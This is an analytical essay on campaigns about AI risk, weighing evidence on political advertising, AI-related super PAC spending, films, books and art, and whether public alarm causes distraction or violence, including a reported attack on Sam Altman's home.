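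The count is a poor measure of advertising about AI risk because Tech Oversight searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online". The search could easily have missed an advertisement that warned about superintelligence but used none of those phrases, and it would have counted one about surveillance by social media companies. Tech Oversight, which wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject, also argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for the message unless it had done well in their own tests. That is reasonable evidence that attacks on technology companies appeal to voters, but little evidence of whether the advertisements changed anyone's view of AI.

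Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Leading the Future wants lighter rules, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won.

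Those records don't show that Leading the Future's advertisements worked better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The contested races also give little support to the idea that money decides elections. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary, and he lost to a candidate who was helped by $8 million in anti-Bores spending. Leading the Future then spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a heavily Republican state.

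Many of the advertisements could not have changed opinion on AI, because they never mentioned it. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the two networks. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also praised Republicans to Republicans and Democrats to Democrats.

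Spending on candidates is closer to lobbying than to public outreach, since the donor hopes to gain a friendly politician, not to change what the public believes. Even then, the politician may not side with the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of the state AI laws its funders oppose. Public First's nonprofit arm had also been promoting him, as part of a $15 million project for Republicans who back safeguards (described in the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*).

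### What randomised studies find

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In most weeks of the campaign, they randomly assigned each person in a new sample to watch either one or two political advertisements or one for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote.

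Across 59 experiments, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in 20 changing their rating by one point. Voting intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. The effects were about as small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and for praise, and in swing states and elsewhere. This suggests that targeting particular audiences is unlikely to make a weak advertisement much more effective.

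Campaigns' own tests give slightly better results. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every experiment that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on one testing platform in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because the archive is complete, unsuccessful advertisements could not be left out.

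| Type of contest | Average shift in vote choice (percentage points) | Typical variation between advertisements (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Below presidential level, 2018 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Below presidential level, 2020 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Presidential, 2020 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

People answered these questions immediately after watching, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when an advertisement appears between programmes at home. Field experiments on real campaigns support that expectation. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own and concluded that the best estimate of the effect on candidate choice is zero. Their nine experiments tested personal contact, so the result is less certain for television. But Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised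 digital advertisements by voting precinct, delivered more than 1.1 million impressions and also found only a small effect on vote share.

The effects of advertising also fade quickly. Coppock, Green and Porter cite an experiment by Gerber and colleagues (2011) in which a candidate for governor of Texas let researchers randomize when his television advertising began in each area. His support rose noticeably where the advertisements ran, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or two.

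### Is AI an easier subject than a candidate?

Advertising probably has larger effects on an unfamiliar issue. Most people who see an advertisement about a presidential candidate already have a party and an opinion, and have heard the opposing arguments. Fewer people have heard a clear argument about superintelligence, and neither American party has a settled position for its voters to adopt. In the archive, advertisements moved people least in the presidential race, where voters knew most, which fits this explanation. Leading the Future acted on the same idea. It spent mainly on primaries, where it thought advertising did more to make candidates known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

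Familiarity can't fully explain why some advertisements persuade more than others. Advertisements in lower-level contests were about twice as persuasive in 2018 as in 2020, and voters were presumably no less familiar with such candidates in 2018. A view that someone forms quickly may also be easy to reverse, especially if the AI industry responds with its own advertisements. And AI is becoming more familiar to the public as hacks and resignations reach the news.

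AI campaigners also need to make the issue more salient, and none of these experiments tested whether an advertisement can do that.

### The cost of persuading one person

A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most:

Cost per person persuaded = price per view × views per person ÷ share of people who change their minds

If a thousand views cost $30 and one view shifts opinion by one percentage point, so that one more person in every hundred agrees, then a thousand views persuade ten people at $3 each. The $30 is an assumption based on the three cents a view that Abramovitch and Chen used for promoting YouTube videos, and television prices vary widely. The other rows change one or two assumptions.

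| Assumptions | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|
| One view each, one-point shift | $3 |
| Eight views each for the same one-point shift | $24 |
| Eight views each, shift of only a tenth of a point | $240 |
| Eight views each, one-point shift, repeated every month for a year because it fades | $288 |

The cost in the first row is almost certainly too low. Hewitt and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, put the typical cost of television advertising in a competitive Senate race at $200 per net vote. With eight views per person at the assumed price, that would imply a shift of 0.12 points, so the third row is closest to what political advertisers have achieved. The Future of Life Institute's $8 million, spread over five states, would persuade about 330,000 people at $24 each, or about 33,000 at $240 each.

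The North Carolina budget also looks small. At the assumed price, $1.2 million buys 40 million views, or between four and five for each of the state's roughly 8.5 million adults. ControlAI thinks seven to ten are necessary. A campaign with that budget might do better to concentrate on a few cities or on the districts of undecided legislators.

Testing an advertisement costs little by comparison. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues use, a simple experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups and cost around $196,000, or 2.5% of $8 million. It would measure only what people think just after watching, but it would identify an advertisement that does nothing.

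General advice can't easily replace testing. Hewitt and colleagues examined many features of advertisements, including tone, emotion and the choice of speaker, and almost none consistently predicted which ones persuaded people from one election to the next. They also found that advertisements are commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average. If a campaign made five advertisements with that much variation, the best would typically be nearly 60% more persuasive than the average, although a test will sometimes pick the wrong one. In their simulations, Senate campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best when they spent 10% to 13% of the money on tests.

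Field experiments can improve targeting too, whereas guessing from demographics who is persuadable may not help. The union-affiliated group Working America ran early experiments to find out who changed their minds. In one state, targeting based on these experiments brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to Kalla and Broockman's brief on their findings. These were doorstep conversations, so the gain from advertising is likely to be smaller.

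### When viewers distrust the payer

AI companies have particular difficulty warning people about AI, because viewers may suspect them of boasting about their products' power or of wanting rules that would burden their rivals. TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* reports mixed reactions to Anthropic's film, including mockery from Sam Altman, who had a motive to criticize it because he runs a competitor. Fast Company Middle East argues that the hostility had little to do with the film itself, because anything Anthropic makes about AI can come across as pandering or trivial.

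Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to agree about the underlying problem. In August 2026, he said that ordinary people "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was arguing against a glossy campaign in praise of AI, but the suspicion applies to warnings too. In the summer's dial tests, warnings from AI executives had already failed to convince conservatives.

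Independent groups have an advantage here, provided that people can tell who they are. The makers of Replacement.AI hid their identities. Hoodline (2025) reports that when a television station contacted them through the site, a man replied, giving his name as Chase Hardin. The press contact for "Protect What's Human" has the same name, which suggests a link with the Future of Life Institute but doesn't prove one. Anonymity suited the joke, but a campaign about companies that escape scrutiny takes a risk if reporters have to work out who paid for it.

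The same distrust hurts the industry. In North Carolina, Democrats ran an advertisement attacking the Republican candidate Laurie Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC, and she lost. Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Bores. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. A safety campaign that takes money from Anthropic could be attacked in a similar way, whatever its advertisements contain.

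### Bigger rivals, softer messages and short memories

AI companies can outspend almost any nonprofit. They spent $383 million on television advertising in 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Fortune favors the lobbyists* (2026), nearly 48 times the most that "Protect What's Human" could cost. Much of that presumably went on product ads, but these also present AI as friendly and useful. The industry also pays for political messages. Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rules instead of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

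Being outspent by the industry is less serious than it looks, because the industry's advertisements also shift opinion only slightly. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll in November said AI would do society more harm than good, despite the companies' spending. The safety side also spent more than the industry in the midterms.

Softening the message may be a more serious mistake. The Future of Life Institute had good reasons to talk about children and work, which do well in message tests and hold together a wide coalition. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. But someone who saw only the advertisements would not learn about the proposed ban on superintelligence, for which the institute had gathered signatures a few months earlier.

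Fading effects are also a bigger problem for AI campaigners than for candidates. A candidate knows the election date and can spend most of the budget just before it. Nobody knows when a decision about superintelligence will come, and a group that pays to keep the public persuaded until then could run out of money first. It can instead save its advertising for the weeks before a legislative vote, or use it to collect email addresses so that it can still reach people after the advertisements stop.

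## Do films, books and art bring AI risk to people who would not seek it out?

A book or film has hours to explain why some people think AI could end humanity, far longer than a 60-second advertisement. People who would ignore a campaign may also come to a book or film through a review or a friend. But the best-known works about AI risk have had modest audiences so far, probably including a good share of people who supported the cause. Earlier films about nuclear war and climate change drew far more people. Some raised concern for a few weeks, and one briefly changed what people bought.

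### How stories persuade

People absorbed in a story seem to argue with it less. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave students a story about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed marked fewer passages as ringing false, and their beliefs afterwards were closer to those the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Presenting the story as fact or as fiction made no difference. But Green and Brock mostly measured absorption and did not control it, so readers who already held those beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

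The average effect of a story is small. *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding the beliefs it promoted. The story therefore accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in people's beliefs (0.17 squared). An effect of that size matters if millions of people see a film, and much less if only thousands do.

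Stories can also make an unfamiliar event easier to picture, and people tend to think events they can picture are more likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested this by telling students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Those who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease. Those who tried to imagine the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description.

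This second result should worry anyone making a film about superintelligence. A believable series of events may make a takeover seem more likely to viewers, but those who still struggle to picture how a computer program could kill them may leave taking the danger less seriously than before.

A work that many people see at once gives them something to talk about, and each knows that the others have seen it. In *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, Arias (2019) tested this in Mexico with a radio drama against domestic violence. People who heard it in public became less accepting of violence, while those who heard it privately hardly changed. The public broadcasts also made people more pessimistic about whether violence would decline, which is a risk for films about AI too. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit whose co-founders appear in the film *The AI Doc*, offers viewers a discussion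 guide on its page of the same name.

### How many people the main works reached

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In an appeal for donations that winter, MIRI (2025) reported that millions of people had viewed the authors' interviews and appearances, but gave no sales total. Far more people have probably heard the authors speak than have read the book, since pre-orders stood at about 5,000 at one point before release. The book cost much more to produce and promote than it earned.

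The book reached some influential readers. Several members of Congress told MIRI that it had affected their thinking, and one, Brad Sherman, held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026. MIRI (2026) announced that the book was available in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian by March that year, with more translations on the way. Few English-language protests or videos will reach people who read it in those languages.

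*The AI Doc* had advantages that most documentaries lack. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, and one of its producers had co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. In it, Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews more than 30 people about AI, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The film opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to its page on The Numbers.

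If tickets cost $12 on average, those two weeks brought in about 106,000 people, or one American adult in 2,500. Even if the film had persuaded every viewer, a national opinion poll would have moved by only 0.04 percentage points. The trailer had 5.8 million YouTube views by April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is more than 50 views for every ticket sold, although a trailer can't explain much.

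The film could reach more people once it was available to watch at home. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced in September that hundreds of millions of people could now see it conveniently. That is the number of people with access to the film, and the announcement included no viewing figures. If even one in a hundred of them watched it, the audience would be many times larger than in cinemas.

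Newsletter sign-ups are one rough measure of what viewers did next. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Theatres Show Apocalyptic-Yet-Optimistic New Movie, 'The AI Doc'* reported that 6,948 people had signed up on the film's website by early April. That is about seven for every hundred tickets sold by then, at the same assumed ticket price. Some of them may have seen only the trailer, and signing up takes much less effort than writing to a legislator, but it gives campaigners a way to contact them again.

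Free works on the internet have done at least as well as the cinema release. About a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and video versions of the scenario have had millions of views. *Writing Doom*, the short film that did well on viewer-minutes per dollar, had 507,000 views on YouTube. These counts include people who left early, whereas most people who buy a cinema ticket stay to the end.

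### Exhibitions and songs

The Misalignment Museum, a temporary exhibition, opened in San Francisco in March 2023. It took the form of a memorial from a future in which AI had killed most of humanity and then regretted it. One sculpture, made entirely of paper clips, showed two people embracing. It referred to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips uses up the whole world to do so. San Francisco probably has more people who know this thought experiment than any other city, but other visitors would have needed an explanation to understand the reference.

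In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety and HiiiWAV, an Oakland organisation that supports musicians and other creators, announced a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. First prize went to a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. The runner-up was about increasingly handing one's life over to AI, and only the third-placed song was about what happens if we build something we can't control. None of the three was mainly about extinction, going by the organisers' descriptions.

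The contest's instructions partly explain this, since they invited songs about life with AI, such as falling for a chatbot or watching a machine learn your job. Musicians also know more about losing work to AI than about superintelligence. The organisers could have asked for songs about extinction, but they would probably have received fewer, and perhaps worse, entries. HiiiWAV's co-founder said the audience at the final, many of whom had never read any AI safety research, "understood exactly what's at stake". Nobody surveyed them, and they may have understood only that AI threatens musicians.

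### What earlier films and art achieved

Campaigners often cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, and *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change. Trippenbach and colleagues list both among works that drew attention to an issue and mobilised the public. Research on these and similar works is less encouraging.

Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, surveyed Americans by telephone shortly before and after the broadcast. Nolan (2010) surveyed cinema audiences before and after they watched *An Inconvenient Truth*, and in a second study followed up with student viewers a month later. Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, compared sales of carbon offsets (payments to reduce emissions elsewhere) within ten miles of a cinema showing the film with sales further away.

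*Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (Lowe et al., 2006) surveyed British audiences of *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which climate change freezes much of the northern hemisphere within days. *Lights, Camera … Action?* (Howell, 2011) followed British viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, which combines documentary footage with scenes set in a ruined world in 2055. Sommer et al. (2019) surveyed 2,662 visitors to *Pollution Pods*, an installation of linked domes that recreated the air of five places, including Delhi and Beijing.

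| Work and researchers | Attitudes | Behaviour | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* (Adams) | Almost no change on nuclear policy | Not measured | Just after the broadcast |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* (Nolan) | More knowledge, concern and willingness to act | Willingness often did not lead to action | Straight after, and a month later |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* (Jacobsen) | Not measured | Offset purchases rose 50% near cinemas showing it, with little sign of repeat purchases | Over two months, and a year later |
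| *The Day After Tomorrow* (Lowe) | More concern, but less belief that extreme events were likely | Many wanted to act but did not know how | Soon after viewing |
| *The Age of Stupid* (Howell) | More concern and motivation, which did not last | Some changes, by viewers' own account | Straight after, and 10–14 weeks later |
| *Pollution Pods* (Sommer) | Slightly stronger intention to act | Visitors did not take up an offer to track their emissions | At the exhibition |

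The result for *The Day After* is the most surprising, because about 100 million people watched it in one evening. Americans may already have made up their minds, since the campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons had brought roughly a million people onto the streets of New York the year before. Weeks of publicity may also have moved opinion before the first survey. After the film, ABC showed the secretary of state defending the government's policy. A survey taken so soon also could not detect any change that came later, once people had talked about the film.

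The film's most important viewer may have been Ronald Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. He had many other reasons, including the freeze campaign and a new Soviet leader, so we can't tell how much the film mattered. Campaigners can reasonably hope that a film about AI will reach a president, but they could pursue that through a private screening, which costs far less than a national release.

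Jacobsen's study is the best evidence that a film can change behaviour, because it used records of what people bought rather than what they said. Places near cinemas and places further away had similar purchasing patterns at other times, so it is less likely that some other difference explains the rise. But buying an offset was unusually easy. Someone could do it online in minutes, without persuading a politician or anyone else. The film's audience was also large. *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in American cinemas, when tickets cost around $6.50, so perhaps 3.7 million people saw it there, about 35 times the estimate for *The AI Doc*.

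*Blackfish*, a 2013 documentary about captive orcas, is another favourite example, and it too gave viewers an easy way to respond, which was to stop visiting SeaWorld. The company ended its orca breeding programme in 2016. Viewers of a film about superintelligence could cancel a chatbot subscription, but the companies' investors would hardly notice unless a great many people did the same.

Art seems to work better when it offers a solution. *Does Activist Art Have the Capacity to Raise Awareness in Audiences?* (Sommer and Klöckner, 2021) draws on 874 responses to 37 works shown around the 2015 climate talks in Paris. The three works that stirred the most emotion and thought were attractive and presented solutions, while dystopian works did less well. This doesn't favour an exhibition that ends with most of humanity dead, although the study measured reactions on the spot and so provides little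 evidence about lasting change.

### Audiences who already agree

People have to choose to buy a ticket or a book, and they usually choose subjects they already care about. Viewers of *The Age of Stupid* were far more concerned about climate change than the general public before they saw the film, and many were already in touch with campaign groups. The audience at the Harvard book talk was also sympathetic from the start.

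AI campaigners have added to this problem by filling seats themselves. MIRI urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend of *The AI Doc* and suggested buying out whole cinemas. It also said that the book might never have made the bestseller list without their help. This tactic makes sense because good early sales persuade cinemas to add screenings and bookshops to stock more copies, but it also means that ticket sales and bestseller rankings partly measure how well organised the supporters are. Buying out a cinema mainly raises the film's ranking unless the supporter fills it with people who know nothing about AI, such as colleagues.

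The same thing happens with other political documentaries. *Melania*, about the American first lady, opened two months before *The AI Doc* to about $7 million, roughly eleven times as much. According to Fortune (2026), 72% of ticket buyers were 55 or older, and it did best in the South. David A. Gross, a film industry consultant, told NPR (2026) that its audience matched Donald Trump's fan base. Ticket buyers loved the film, but it probably changed very few people's views.

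Books about AI risk do reach some readers outside the field. Jeremy Williams, who writes a blog about the environment, reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in November 2026, more than a year after publication. In *Book review* (Williams, 2026), he explains that the book wasn't on his reading list and calls its title hyperbolic. But even he had spent much of the year reading about AI. People who never read about the subject are more likely to come across it on Netflix, where subscribers can try a film without paying extra.

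### Luck and delay

Strong backing does not guarantee a film a large audience. *The AI Doc* had famous filmmakers, a major distributor and organised supporters, yet it earned only $822 per cinema in its first weekend, or about 70 tickets over three days. Suzy Shepherd, who made *Writing Doom*, told the Future of Life Institute podcast that she worked mainly as a freelance video editor and had done almost no fiction since university. Her film won the institute's grand prize and drew about five times as many viewers on YouTube as *The AI Doc* did in American cinemas.

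A funder who can't predict which work will succeed can pay for several cheap ones and promote the best. The institute's contest worked roughly like this, because it rewarded a film that already existed. The approach suits short films and songs, but feature films cost too much to make in batches.

Books and films are also slow. *Obsolete*, a 2026 book that argues for stopping the development of AI that can replace all human labour, took nearly three years to write. Its wide release was set for 23 June, weeks after copies were ready (Garrison, *"Sam Altman Would Hate It." My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*). The full story of the Hugging Face hack came out that August, too late for the book to include it, while a YouTube creator could cover it within days.

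A delay can sometimes help a film reach more people. *The AI Doc* had left cinemas long before the hack, but it reached Netflix in September, when the Anthropic researcher's resignation was in the news, and probably drew more curious viewers that month than it would have in March. Nobody planned this, but campaigners can prepare for the next time AI is in the news by keeping finished films, discussion guides and screening rights ready.

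### Works that people interpret differently

A filmmaker who wants a wide audience has good reason to include both sides, and Roher did. He hears first from people who fear AI, then from people who expect it to cure diseases and end drudgery, and ends up somewhere in between. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) found this approach frustratingly noncommittal on the surface, but also a fair reflection of how uncertain everyone is. Reality TV World's *Sundance movie review* praised the film for explaining the dangers while "allaying the most extreme fears". The film may therefore be a poor choice for a campaigner who wants to raise those fears in a friend.

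The film's balance may have made it more believable to sceptics and probably helped Roher get interviews with three chief executives. But viewers who leave unsure of its message also don't know what to do. The film ends with five things people can do, yet one viewer complained that its advice to "get involved" was unconvincing because Roher had not asked the executives what they would do themselves.

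Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American company presses on with dangerous AI partly because a Chinese rival is close behind. The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and wanted to warn people about losing control of AI, but some critics think many readers took it mainly as a warning about competition with China. A reader who worries about China may conclude that America should go faster, rather than that the two countries need a treaty to avoid losing control.

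Books leave less room for this, because authors can state their conclusion and answer objections. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes its point plainly. But a blunt claim also invites people to reject it outright, and journalists' reactions to the book were often polarised. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with examples that didn't quite make sense. The book was written for newcomers, who may stop reading if they spot a bad example.

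### When the danger looks like science fiction

Most people first met the idea of hostile AI in films such as *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that these films help people imagine a loss of control, but worry that they also make it seem like fantasy. The British study of *The Day After Tomorrow* partly supports this worry. Viewers became more anxious about climate change but thought extreme events less likely, and they had trouble separating the science from the drama. The film exaggerated the speed of climate change so much that some viewers may have discounted the real danger too.

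The problem may be implausibility more than fiction. That would reconcile this result with Green and Brock's finding that a fiction label made no difference, since a murder in a shopping mall is plausible even when invented, while a sudden ice age is not. If implausibility is the problem, a filmmaker can make up the characters and plot but should keep the AI's abilities close to what real systems can do or what researchers seriously expect.

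Campaigners can also openly admit that AI risk sounds like *Terminator*. The Engagious script that did this, and also described the Hugging Face hack, still made catastrophe seem plausible to both conservatives and liberals. People were going to think of the film anyway, and a speaker who mentions it first can explain what it gets wrong.

*Writing Doom* builds its story on this idea. Its characters are television writers who want a superintelligent AI in their next series. Only one of them is an AI researcher, and devitoska (2025), in *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence*, notes that this character avoids technical language. Viewers can therefore hear the characters raise objections they might have themselves. The blogger came across the film while scrolling through YouTube and watched it to the end. Most viewers presumably stop sooner, but at 27 minutes the film is short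 enough to show in a classroom or before a discussion, where people who would never have clicked on it will see all of it.

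## Can public alarm about AI make matters worse?

Some critics object to alarming the public about AI through any channel. They say warnings of extinction distract from present harms, encourage violence, make AI a partisan issue, or create a movement nobody can control. Researchers have directly tested only the claim about distraction, and found little support for it. There has been one serious case of violence, and people disagree about what it means. The other objections rest mostly on reasoning and a few historical examples.

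### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how society judges risks, quotes the editorial and disputes it. The editors' complaint makes sense if attention is limited, because every story about extinction leaves less room for stories about biased algorithms, deepfakes and lost jobs.

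*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments in 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are within ten years, and how much they would matter.

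If warnings of catastrophe distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change after reading about catastrophe | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | No |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | No |
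| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | Yes |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | Yes |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | Yes |

The last column uses a stricter standard than usual because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some apparent effects by chance.

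Only one rating of present harms fell, and that drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, people who read about catastrophe also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because they came to see AI as more powerful in general. Participants thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

The experiments have limits. People can rate two harms nine out of ten each, but a legislator with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. Participants also read only five headlines and answered immediately, so the study can't show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

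Distraction could still happen inside institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, citing Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Nobody has tested this experimentally. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, counters that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. This is weak reassurance, since a company can express concern without changing much. Researchers could learn more by measuring how parliamentary hearings, grants and regulators' staff time shifted after the warnings of 2023.

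### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It hit a security gate and started a small fire, which guards put out, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

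Prosecutors allege that he threw the bomb and meant to kill Altman. The Justice Department says he hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair, threatened to kill anyone inside, and was carrying kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning". According to the authorities, the document warned of humanity's "impending extinction" and threatened several AI executives. In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, "I must lead by example", as Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) reports.

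The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender called the case a "property crime, at best" (WOKV, *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*, 2026). The district attorney replied that the attack was targeted and that she had evidence for the charges. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have helped him. On 8 July, a judge set the preliminary hearing, which will decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that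 the defence says he had acute psychosis at the time. No court had yet ruled on the charges.

Moreno-Gama joined the public Discord server of the campaign group PauseAI about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which condemns the attack. PauseAI says that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he never held a role or attended an event. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'* describes posts that grew more urgent over time. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

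Within days, people were arguing over who was to blame. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Others pointed out that AI executives have also warned of disaster. Altman suggested a critical magazine profile of him might have played a part, but he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

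The argument for blaming the warnings is that they make violence look reasonable. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that someone convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone might see burning down a company's headquarters as the lesser evil. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, does not blame the safety community for the attack. But he told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Inquirer, that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so efforts to prevent radicalisation must be continuous.

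One case can't show that the warnings caused the violence. Many millions of people have heard them and done nothing violent. If the defence is right about psychosis, he might have harmed someone anyway, although the warnings could still have influenced his choice of target. Transformer compares AI with climate change, where decades of dire warnings have not produced the violence one might expect. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate change has many causes and unfolds slowly, whereas AI campaigners often name a handful of companies and say that time is short.

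Talking about nearer harms would not remove the danger either. Days before the attack in San Francisco, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, though police had not confirmed a motive. Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in one year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

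PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because frightened people otherwise act alone with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, but the Altman case offers little support for it. If prosecutors are right, the accused man carried out the attack despite two years on PauseAI's server and a warning from a moderator. But he had never joined the group's protests or campaigns, where other people would have got to know him. A better example is from November 2025, when a man associated with Stop AI disappeared. The group's members feared he might be a danger to himself or others and alerted the AI companies, though they knew of no specific threat.

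Campaigners can at least avoid language that sounds like an instruction. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, after just over two weeks. Transformer reports that podcast clips had emerged in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down.

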